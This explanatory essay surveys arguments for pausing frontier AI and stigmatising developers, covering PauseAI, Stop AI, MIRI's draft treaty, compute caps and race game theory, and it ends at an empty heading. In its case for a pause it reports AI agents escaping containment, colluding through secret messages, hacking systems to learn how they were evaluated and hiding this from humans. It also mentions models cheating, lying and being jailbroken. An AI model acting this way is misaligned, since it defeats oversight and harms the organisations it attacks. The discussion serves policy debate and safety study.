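# Pausing Frontier AI Development and Stigmatising Its Developers: Arguments and Evidence

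## What a pause is, what stigma is, and who is calling for them

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence systems of the day and the work of building more capable ones. Since 2023, several campaign groups have demanded that this work stop, at least until developers can show that they know how to keep the resulting systems under control. The best known is PauseAI, a volunteer network that began in the Netherlands. Some people in and around the movement also want the work to carry a stigma, so that engineers, investors and politicians hesitate to get involved. Both demands usually stem from the fear that AI could kill everyone or take control of the future away from people, though many who join the movement worry more about jobs or surveillance.

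### How companies build frontier AI

A frontier model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Engineers feed the network huge amounts of text, images and computer code, and an automatic procedure gradually adjusts the values to improve its predictions of what comes next. Later, the model is trained on tasks such as writing programs, and a similar procedure strengthens whatever earned a good score. The developers choose the data and the scoring but not the values themselves, so they cannot simply inspect the values to find out what the finished system will do in a new situation. Alignment is the attempt to solve this problem by making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or users intend. Researchers distinguish capabilities work, which makes systems more able, from safety work, which aims to make them less dangerous. The two overlap,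 since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

The ingredients are computing power ("compute"), data, specialist staff and a lot of money, and some of them come from very few places. Rob Wiblin, who writes for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (2026) that a few thousand people have the know-how to pursue superintelligent AI. He adds that the attempt takes tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines, which come from a handful of factories and sit in enormous buildings at known locations. PauseAI says in its *Theory of Change* that Nvidia designs virtually all the chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, and TSMC relies on lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML. The claim about Nvidia is too strong, since Google trains its models on chips it designs itself, but Google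 also depends on TSMC and ASML.

The companies are also few. Protesters in San Francisco and London have mostly marched to the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. A small number of Chinese companies compete with them. Campaigners can conclude from this concentration that a government could stop the work by controlling the chips, without having to police every programmer. They can also conclude that a movement hoping to deprive the field of talent would have to persuade thousands of people rather than millions.

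These companies say they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive work, or superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in nearly all of it. The companies, their leaders and their staff are therefore AGI developers. There is no agreed test for either term. OpenAI released a model named Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The protest group Stop AI uses AGI to mean smarter-than-human AI, which is closer to what others call superintelligence. A ban on AGI might therefore cover a product already on sale, or only its successors, depending on how the law defined AGI.

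### Pauses, halts and pacing

A pause is a temporary stop to building more capable frontier AI. Work resumes once certain conditions are met. A halt has no planned end date. Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development, or building the means to slow it, without stopping now. All three concern future systems, and none in itself requires anyone to switch off existing ones.

Campaigners use these terms less precisely. PauseAI formally demands a worldwide "halt" to frontier development until people know how to continue it safely and under democratic control. This is a pause because it has a condition for ending. Its length depends on that condition, which PauseAI words in more than one way. PauseAI's *About Us* would let the work resume when "we can prove it's safe", which is a harder standard to meet than knowing how to do it safely. *Say No To Reckless AI*, a declaration on the campaign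 site Stop the Race to Replace Humans, would prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. Either of those could take decades or never arrive, and a conditional stop would then have the same practical effect as a permanent one.

A pause's scope matters as much as its length. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed both a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI development more generally. The ban alone would let companies keep improving their models up to some limit, which the pause would not allow. Lawmakers who want to set such a limit numerically often use a compute threshold, a legal cap on how many arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model, because operations are easier to measure than intelligence.

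Pacing is the version that some developers say they accept. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 12 September 2026 that the industry must slow the pace at which it improves its models' capabilities. The company's Anthropic Institute had earlier said that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" such work. Sloan, in *Stop AI march*, quotes that sentence and sees the spirit of the protesters' demand in it. That reading is generous, because someone can want the option without ever using it. Wiblin, who does not speak for an AI company, also writes of a treaty between the United States and China to "pace" the frontier, by which he means that the two countries would develop superintelligence carefully rather than renounce it.

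### From criticism to stigma

Reputational pressure is any attempt to change conduct by threatening somebody's standing, and people often confuse its forms. Criticism means saying that a decision was wrong. Shaming goes further and means publicly condemning a named person or organisation to change their conduct or that of others who are watching. Ostracism means refusing to associate with someone, which in a research field includes withholding invitations and collaboration as well as friendship. Customers boycott a firm when they stop buying from it, and investors divest when they sell their shares.

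Stigma is a lasting social mark rather than an act. It makes others avoid or think less of everyone associated with an activity. A campaigner can shame an executive in an afternoon, but stigma follows only if other people, such as the executive's recruits, bankers and neighbours, keep reacting that way long afterwards.

The target of the stigma also matters. Campaigners can condemn an activity, such as training a superintelligent system, without naming anybody. They can name a company, as PauseAI did in June 2025 when it protested outside Google DeepMind's London office and accused the firm of breaking its safety commitments. They can name leaders, as the San Francisco protest group Stop The AI Race did when it addressed a march to Musk, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They can also condemn staff, including researchers in their first job. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US,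 extends the condemnation to people outside the companies. In a post that a commenter reproduced beneath the announcement *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, she wrote that it is wrong to work for the AI companies, to defend them, or "to have friends who have a stake in disempowering or destroying humanity".

The people targeted by stigma have different ways to respond. A chief executive can sign a pledge or change the company's plans, but most employees can only argue from inside or resign. Someone who has worked on frontier models can escape a stigma on the activity by giving it up, but a stigma on the person may outlast the job. Stigmatising a whole company affects its safety researchers as well as the engineers scaling up the next model, whether or not the campaigners intend it.

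### From an open letter to a walkout

The campaign for a pause took its name and its first demand from an open letter. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published it in March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No major developer stopped, and Elon Musk, who had also signed, announced the AI company xAI about four months later.

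Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht that May. The group held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. The Future of Life Institute, whose letter inspired the group's name, is now its largest single funder, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* by the Fortune reporter Sharon Goldman (2026). For about its first two years, PauseAI was loosely organised and made many of its decisions on a sprawling chat server. According to a mid-2026 funding appeal by da Rui and Fournes, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, the organisation now has a board that includes Meindertsma, a federation of more than fifteen national groups, and a small paid executive led by Maxime Fournes, who spent about ten years in deep learning. Every chapter adopts the same values, public positions and code of conduct, and the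 central organisation can revoke a chapter's licence to use the brand. All of this had cost less than $600,000 over three years.

Da Rui and Fournes call the pause an instrument and say they would back a better one if it appeared. They describe PauseAI using a scheme by the movement strategist Bill Moyer, in which the "Rebel" forces an issue onto the agenda through defiance, while the "Change Agent" organises ordinary citizens and gradually wins over the majority. PauseAI claims the Change Agent role and says it marches to show politicians how many voters care.

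PauseAI US is separate from PauseAI but also campaigns for an international treaty. Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology, founded it after the 2023 letter because she saw a way to help that nobody was trying, according to the Future of Life Institute's profile *Holly Elmore*. It registered as a nonprofit in California on 24 January 2024, according to PauseAI's legal page. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, Elmore described it as legally separate from the other PauseAIs but still "the official PauseAI of the United States".

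PauseAI withdrew that blessing later in 2026, announcing that it "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership". In passages that readers quoted under the announcement, PauseAI explained that it endorses pointing out harmful actions but condemns attacks on character, which it considers incompatible with its commitment to nonviolence. Several readers thought this distinction was untenable. One replied that actions are among the best evidence of character. Another suggested that organisations stick to what they can verify, such as a company's broken promise, and leave judgements about motives to individuals.

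An earlier split was over breaking the law. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter were both involved in PauseAI before founding Stop AI in 2024, and Elmore told Goldman that she had kicked them out because they wanted illegal civil disobedience. Stop AI also makes a stronger demand, for a halt rather than a pause. In *SF protesters warn of 'human extinction' with AI's increasing intelligence* (Campbell, 2025), a report on a protest at OpenAI, Kirchner asked for a permanent ban on both AGI and superintelligence. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) says the group wants the ban to be international and binding. Stop AI says that it removed both founders in 2025 and that its present leaders are committed to nonviolence.

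Stop the AI Race, which the activist Michaël Trazzi organises, at first asked only for a conditional promise. At its march in March 2026, it called on every chief executive to promise publicly to pause if every other major lab did the same. exchange4media's *‘Stop the AI Race’* notes that this is not a call for an immediate or indefinite shutdown. A company could sign and continue at full speed until its last rival had signed too. After Amodei and Altman called for government to help pace frontier development, the group changed its target. *Michael Trazzi's quick takes* announced a march to ask San Francisco's mayor and board of supervisors to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause within the city.

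Irreplaceable brought in organisations with other grievances. The partners in its *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, called for 20 October 2026, included National Nurses United, the Women's March and the climate group Sunrise Movement, as well as Stop the AI Race. The organisers accuse the companies of stealing people's work, destroying jobs, wrecking the climate and spying on communities, and also cite the developers' own warnings of extinction. The word "freeze" comes from the campaign against the nuclear arms race, whose supporters filled New York's Central Park in June 1982.

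### Wanting a pause and wanting stigma

Whether frontier AI development should stop is a separate question from how to treat the people doing it. PauseAI wants development to stop and asks for courtesy towards developers. Its *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, published after attacks on Altman and his home, says the group rejects personal attacks because they are unethical, whatever they might do for its goals. This position still leaves room for stigmatising the work. Da Rui and Fournes hope to shift social norms "away from tolerating continued frontier AI development", which comes close to stigmatising the activity but not the people doing it.

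Someone can also support stigma without expecting a pause. A person who expects no treaty in time may still want graduates to turn down jobs at OpenAI, because they think each refusal slows the company a little or at least keeps one more person out of it. PauseAI US wants a treaty but tells donors it can do good without one, since most of its effect will probably come from moving the Overton window, the range of policies people can propose and still be taken seriously. Someone can also want neither a pause nor stigma, like the commenter under the disendorsement who disagreed with pausing AI and also found the American leadership counterproductive.

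In practice, many people hold a view on one question because of their view on the other. Another commenter in the same discussion thought a taboo on AI research was almost necessary for any lasting shutdown. PauseAI believes that vilification drives away the people whose agreement a pause would need. These are competing predictions about how others will react, which evidence can help test.

The views of individual supporters do not reliably show a group's position. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiled Laiba Rehman, a PauseAI volunteer who has put an astrophysics degree on hold and believes that AI could bring about human extinction within two years. The organisation rejects the label "doomers" and calls a pause entirely achievable. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on the appeal by da Rui and Fournes, estimated that about half of those who join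 are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances. According to PauseAI's organisation page, national groups typically have their own websites, accounts and legal identity, so a post under the PauseAI name may come from a single chapter. Anyone can join the chat server, and the man accused of trying to firebomb Altman's house in April 2026 had posted 34 messages there. PauseAI says that he was never a member and that none of the messages explicitly called for violence.

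## The case for stopping frontier AI development

PauseAI and most others who want frontier development stopped rely on much the same argument. So does the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that has worked on AI risk for about two decades. In numbered steps, it runs:

1. Superintelligence may come soon, perhaps within a few years.
2. Nobody can yet make it reliably safe.
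3. A failure could be irreversible.
4. Companies in a race will not stop alone.
5. Governments should therefore stop the work until developers can show that it is safe.

The last step, the conclusion, does not strictly follow from the other four. It also requires the judgement that a stop would lower the risk by enough to justify what people would give up. Critics direct many of their objections at this judgement, especially those about rivals and lost benefits, but each of the other steps is open to dispute too.

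### Superintelligence may come soon

The best new evidence concerns the speed of progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, placed staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026 to find out whether AI was accelerating the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR relied on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers.

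The likely cause of the acceleration matters more to the argument than the exact figure. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. If AI helps people build better AI, which then helps them more, progress could be faster than any forecast based on past trends. Amodei calls this recursive self-improvement in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and writes that it is starting to happen across the industry.

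METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. But METR also saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Another, less dramatic explanation is that OpenAI and Anthropic may have each got the same one-off gain at different times, with little contribution from AI assistance. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when "reasoning" models arrived. Developers train these by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. Anthropic's models made a similar jump in late 2025.

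OpenAI's figures make it hard to accept that reasoning training is the full explanation. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined the error OpenAI's models make when predicting text, measured before any reinforcement learning. This error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Reasoning training cannot directly explain this gain, because the error is measured before that training begins. However, the figures come from a different company, and OpenAI measured the error on material from its own codebase.

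None of this shows when superintelligence will arrive. A company can double its rate of progress on well-specified tasks and still be far from a system that surpasses people at everything. In MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) cite independent experts whose median dates for AI that automates AI research range from 2028 to 2033. They think substantially superhuman AI might follow within months or a few years. The premise requires only a serious chance of this, which the evidence from 2026 supports.

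### Nobody can yet make it reliably safe

Scher and colleagues argue that the field's record on easier problems gives little reason to trust it with superintelligence. Users can still get around a model's safeguards by how they word their requests, and models sometimes cheat on tasks or lie to users despite their developers' best efforts. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes one of the better defences. Testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers to ten test questions, and none of them got all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

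*Pause AI Development NOW* (Sanders, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 that illustrates this premise. According to Sanders, OpenAI gave some extremely difficult problems to agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) that it meant to keep off the internet. Over 1,000 agents got online anyway and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages. They hacked into another company's computers to find out how OpenAI was evaluating them, and later hacked into OpenAI itself, and none of them alerted a human.

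Amodei adds that agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and attacked targets unrelated to their task. He says nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But he worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm that is no better aligned could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet.

The incident is good evidence that a leading developer could neither predict nor contain its own agents. It is weaker evidence about whether alignment is possible. Amodei thinks today's models are very useful for studying what goes wrong, and that another year or two of this research could greatly reduce the danger. Scher and colleagues are much less hopeful. They expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a mistake.

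AI companies hope to have AI do much of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues concede that this might work if developers were far more cautious than they are now, but call it an irresponsible gamble. Early AGI might be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and making it stronger would increase the danger. It would also have to be aligned already or do useful work despite being misaligned.

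### A failure could be irreversible

Scher and colleagues believe that humanity could probably survive most AI disasters, including wars, engineered pandemics and mass cyberattacks. They treat losing control of a superintelligence as a different kind of risk. Such a system might kill people deliberately, for example to stop them from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that do not include human survival. Engineers usually make a technology safe by learning from its accidents, but they could not do so if an accident caused human extinction.

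Nobody has seen this happen, so the premise rests on reasoning and expert judgement. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. That year Yoshua Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and Amodei has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at 10 to 25%. These are informed guesses, and not everyone who made them had extinction in mind, but they show that the worry is common among people who build AI.

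Scher and colleagues say that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, and note that governments strictly regulate nuclear power for risks hundreds of times less likely. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten thousand could agree that alignment is unsolved and still oppose stopping development.

### Companies in a race will not stop alone

Much of the evidence for stopping comes from the companies themselves. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a global pause but warned that if one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) reported the company's view that a real pause would need several major companies, notably in the United States and China, to stop together under rules that everyone could check. Finke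 recalls that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they favoured a slower pace, though they doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

Companies have an obvious interest in saying they cannot stop. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slower pace. Still, a company can make small concessions alone. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), mentions a large training run that Anthropic has put off until January 2027. For a leading company, a delay of a few months is a far smaller sacrifice than an open-ended stop would be.

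A country that pauses alone also risks losing its lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States did so, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next competitor might catch up in a couple of years.

### Why stop now rather than later

Scher and colleagues argue that governments should not wait until the danger is closer, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability. Once such a model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new models, which requires much more intrusive monitoring. Waiting also lets more chips spread around the world.

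*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's assessment of Anthropic's August 2026 report, lends some support to the first point. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a developer and an outside team with access to its data can disagree about whether models have crossed a warning threshold, a government that plans to stop development just before it becomes dangerous will need a wide safety margin.

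The case for a stop also depends on what it would achieve. Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He now thinks extra time would be useful, but proposes slowing development rather than stopping it. MIRI wants a much longer stop because nobody knows how hard alignment will be.

### Reasons that do not depend on extinction

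People who think superintelligence would be perfectly safe can still object to companies building it, for example because nobody consented to it. An engineering breakthrough in safety would not alone satisfy campaigners who also demand public buy-in. PauseAI wants democratic control because it considers a superintelligence too powerful for a single company or country to control.

Another objection is about concentrated power, and it becomes stronger if alignment works. Scher and colleagues warn that whoever controlled an obedient superintelligence might gain unrivalled economic and military strength, and that on the current path perhaps one to ten people would be in that position. Karpf makes a related objection that does not depend on superintelligence. He opposes letting a handful of companies race for market share and then write their own rules.

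Work is the most immediate concern for many of the movement's allies. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and PauseAI all endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI.

These arguments win support from people who care little about extinction, but they do not always lead to a pause. Stronger regulation might satisfy Karpf. Existing models can put people out of work, and they would stay in use if development of new ones stopped. Supporters with different reasons for a pause would also want to end it at different times, since proof that a system is safe would not settle who should own it.

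### Pause, shutdown and ban

In a March 2023 essay for Time magazine, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for much more than PauseAI's conditional pause. He had refused to sign the letter calling for a six-month pause because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted governments to shut down the large clusters of AI chips and ban big training runs worldwide and indefinitely, with no exception for militaries. He also said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an airstrike.

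Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. MIRI's draft treaty addresses the same fear but is less drastic than the *Time* essay, because it would keep existing chips and models in use under supervision.

Others want a permanent ban or lighter restrictions. Senator Sanders's bill to permanently ban superintelligence would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence' as tech CEOs urge*). The treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) would let large training runs go ahead under strict oversight, but a network of national safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. PauseAI would instead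 require developers to prove that they should be allowed to continue.

### How PauseAI's plan would work

PauseAI (2025) set out its demands in a proposal dated 4 February 2025, and its German chapter was still asking for much the same pause in November 2026. Any country could pause immediately, and PauseAI thinks the United States should, but it does not expect countries to give up their advantage for long while others carry on. It therefore wants a treaty negotiated far faster than usual, with both the United States and China involved and no single country able to veto it. The last two conditions are hard to combine, because if the treaty cannot work without China, China can block it by staying away.

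The treaty would create an international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Developers would need its approval to train a model above a certain size and again to release it. The strictest rule would cover any general-purpose model that meets one of three criteria:

- It has more than 10^12 parameters, the adjustable values inside the network.
- Its training takes more than 10^25 operations.
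- Its makers expect it to score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

A developer could train such a model only if its safety "can be guaranteed". If alignment turned out to be unsolvable, nobody could ever train one. To detect cheating, the agency would track chips, monitor electricity use, inspect data centres and reward whistleblowers.

An earlier version, which PauseAI (2024) dated October 2024, used GPT-4's abilities as the third criterion. A fixed test score is easier to check and does not become more lenient as training methods improve. But GPT-4 scored about 86% in 2023, and much cheaper models have since done better, so the rule would now cover many systems that nobody considers frontier AI.

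PauseAI hopes to get governments to negotiate by growing its membership. In its plan, protests attract attention and recruits, volunteers lobby their representatives, and politicians eventually feel responsible enough to open negotiations. PauseAI expects a small group of countries to begin and others to join, as it says happened with blinding laser weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals. PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026) describes a rally of about 90 people in Berlin who wanted Germany to start talks with other EU members and partners such as Britain.

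PauseAI also believes that, even without a treaty, the whole industry would have to pause if Nvidia, TSMC or ASML stopped work or their governments made them stop. That would cut off the supply of new chips, but developers could keep training with the ones they already have. MIRI's draft covers existing chips as well.

### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and three colleagues at MIRI published their draft treaty in November 2025. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China through an executive council, which could later admit other powers. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the annotated version on the book's website, would deny countries outside the treaty any AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised.

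The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and allow smaller runs without permission. This limit is low compared with the estimates that Scher and colleagues cite for existing models, which are about 4 × 10^24 operations for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Neither was the most capable model of 2025. The authors chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

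To enforce the ceiling, governments would have to find the world's AI chips. Intelligence agencies and police would trace them through sales records, power consumption, inspections and informants, and follow new chips from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep the equivalent of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The limit is so low because even 16 chips could eventually train a restricted model. At half its peak speed, an H100 performs about 5 × 10^14 operations a second, so 16 of them would take roughly two weeks to reach the monitored threshold and four years to reach the banned one. Inside the monitored sites, inspectors would check whether chips were running existing models or training new ones.

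The agreement would also restrict research, because better algorithms can produce a more capable model from the same chips. Scher and colleagues admit this is controversial and normally a bad idea. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, few enough for governments to interview them and protect whistleblowers. Developers doing medium-sized training runs would have to use approved methods, so an unfamiliar algorithm could be a sign of forbidden research. Specialised systems such as self-driving cars would be exempt.

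If a country openly defied the ban, the coalition would start with export controls and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would end America's lead and give governments powers they could abuse. They think the agreement would have been technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if countries had adopted it in 2025, but that progress in AI could weaken it. They also acknowledge that the political will does not exist, and suggest starting with transparency measures and building from there.

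### Why a fixed cap loosens

A model's capability depends only partly on how much computing power its developer uses. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that training becomes about six times as efficient each year, so after one year a developer could get the same result with a sixth of the operations. After two years, a training run at an unchanged limit would yield roughly what 36 times the computing power would have yielded when the limit took effect. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold a year.

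| Years under an unchanged cap | Effective increase at 3× a year | Effective increase at 6× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 9 | 36 |
| 5 | 243 | 7,776 |

Under MIRI's ceiling of 10^24, a developer could match a DeepSeek-R1-sized run from 2025 after about nine months at the faster rate, or fifteen months at the slower one. At the faster rate, to keep the limits as strict as they were at the start, negotiators would have to lower the ceiling to about 2.8 × 10^22 after two years and cut the limit on unmonitored chips from 16 to less than half a chip. Inspectors would then have to look for ordinary computers in people's homes, which Scher and colleagues think might be impossible and would certainly be wrong. They propose restricting research mainly to avoid this.

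The factor of 36 could be too high under a strict cap. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help large training runs far more than small ones. If governments banned large runs, small runs would miss some of those gains, and a ban on research would slow progress further. But AI that speeds up research could push the rate above sixfold.

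Figures from Anthropic suggest that some existing compute thresholds are too high to act as a ceiling. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. California's 2025 frontier AI law uses that number to define a frontier model. A cap at that level would have allowed most of Anthropic's 2026 releases. PauseAI's threshold is ten times lower and MIRI's is a hundred times lower, so they would have blocked more of them, but Kaplan gives only an upper bound on the operations used, so the number is unknown.

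backslashN thinks the disclosure is really bad news for most treaties that depend on checking compute. Nesov is less sure, since the largest Claude models may have used more than 10^26 operations and it is unclear how much computing the most dangerous abilities require. Another commenter in the discussion concludes that secret projects would be easier than planners had assumed, and that a pause therefore could not last as long.

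Negotiators could limit something other than compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on the prediction error that Cotra and Denain examined. This error falls when algorithms improve as well as when developers use more chips. But Kaplan notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Finke suggests restricting abilities directly, for example by banning systems that can copy themselves without human help. Such a ban comes closest to addressing what people fear, but a determined developer could game any existing test for such abilities.

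### Who decides when to resume

Scher and colleagues leave open the exact conditions for ending their agreement. They suggest that alignment researchers should first have a years-long record of success and agree on which methods work. They also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to carry the work forward. They think this could take decades.

Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, looked at how nine treaties and protocols on weapons and the environment can end, and found that none names an achievement that would end it. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied country may leave. He weighs conditions for ending an AI treaty by how well they track the real danger, how easily countries could verify them, how much freedom they leave governments and whether they have worked before. A fixed time limit is simple to verify, but companies could spend the period preparing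 to race again. Progress in safety research and social preparedness tracks the danger best, but governments would struggle to agree on how much is enough.

Finke proposes a compromise: a five-year cap on training compute, while a new organisation draws up the conditions for raising it. These would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. A country could withdraw because of extraordinary events by giving four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build. Finke recognises that a compute cap alone would not pause AI development. If training efficiency improved sixfold a year, developers could achieve nearly 8,000 times as much with the same compute after five years.

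If the countries could not agree on conditions by then, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. If it ended, companies could resume building larger models without anyone having shown that doing so was safe. PauseAI would keep the ban in place until the safety question was resolved.

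## The case against a pause, and the case for preparing one

Some people oppose a pause because they think the fear of superintelligence is far-fetched, so they believe a pause would justify almost no sacrifice. Others take the danger seriously but expect a pause to fail or make things worse, and their objections are harder to answer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to popularise concern about the danger, now partly shares their view. Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people alive today could gain so much from superintelligence that even a high risk may be worth accepting.

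Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, is more favourable to slowing down. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he says that anyone who admits humanity might need a slowdown to survive, but opposes one anyway, is in effect planning to die if one proves necessary. He also thinks some ways of slowing down would do more harm than good.

### A rival gets ahead

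The most common objection to a pause is that China won't join it. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," and added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Companies make the same argument about each other. A developer that stops alone loses customers and staff, and the public still faces the risk from other developers, who may be less careful.

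Even an international pause could have this effect if the work moved elsewhere. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists fourteen ways a pause could backfire, and several involve such a move. Development could go to less cooperative countries, or to secret programmes run by governments that had signed the agreement. If the rules exempted national security, it could also move into the military, where there is less public oversight and more interest in destructive uses.

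PauseAI and MIRI largely accept the point about stopping alone, which is why they want a treaty. Their opponents reply that no treaty is feasible. In AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace finds it odd that people who expect to build a machine that could remake the world call it delusional to try to coordinate a lot of people. She has no firm view on whether to slow down, but thinks the idea deserves real effort before anyone rules it out.

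### The race as a game

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back. Carlsmith thinks the prisoner's dilemma could be the wrong model. An AI catastrophe would kill the winner too, so a country might not want to race if its rival was holding back.

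In Carlsmith's example, a country thinks there is a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, a 60% chance if its rival does, and a 10% chance eventually if neither rushes. Suppose the rival makes the same estimates with the roles reversed, and that each country is equally likely to win if both race. Carlsmith gives only the risks, so the outcomes are compared here using invented scores: 0 for extinction, 40 for a future led by the rival, 70 for a shared future, and 100 for a future led by one's own country.

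A country that races alone then scores 50 on average, half of 100. A country that holds back while its rival races scores 16, or 40% of 40. The table lists country A's score first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 63, 63 | 16, 50 |
| A races | 50, 16 | 33, 33 |

A does better by matching B, holding back if B holds back and racing if B races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. The outcome is stable if both countries hold back or if both race. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 57% chance that B will.

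Now suppose both governments think the risks are only a tenth as large, at 5%, 6% and 1%. If the rival holds back, racing scores 95 and holding back scores 69. If the rival races, racing scores 66 and holding back scores 38. Racing is now the better choice whatever the rival does, although both governments would be slightly better off if neither raced. This is a true prisoner's dilemma, and only the governments' beliefs about how dangerous AI is have changed. Persuading a rival government that the danger is real could therefore help bring about a pause as much as any promise would.

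Carlsmith admits that the real situation could be worse than either game. A government that sees no danger may race regardless and have no interest in a deal. The real race also has more than two players.

### What verification changes

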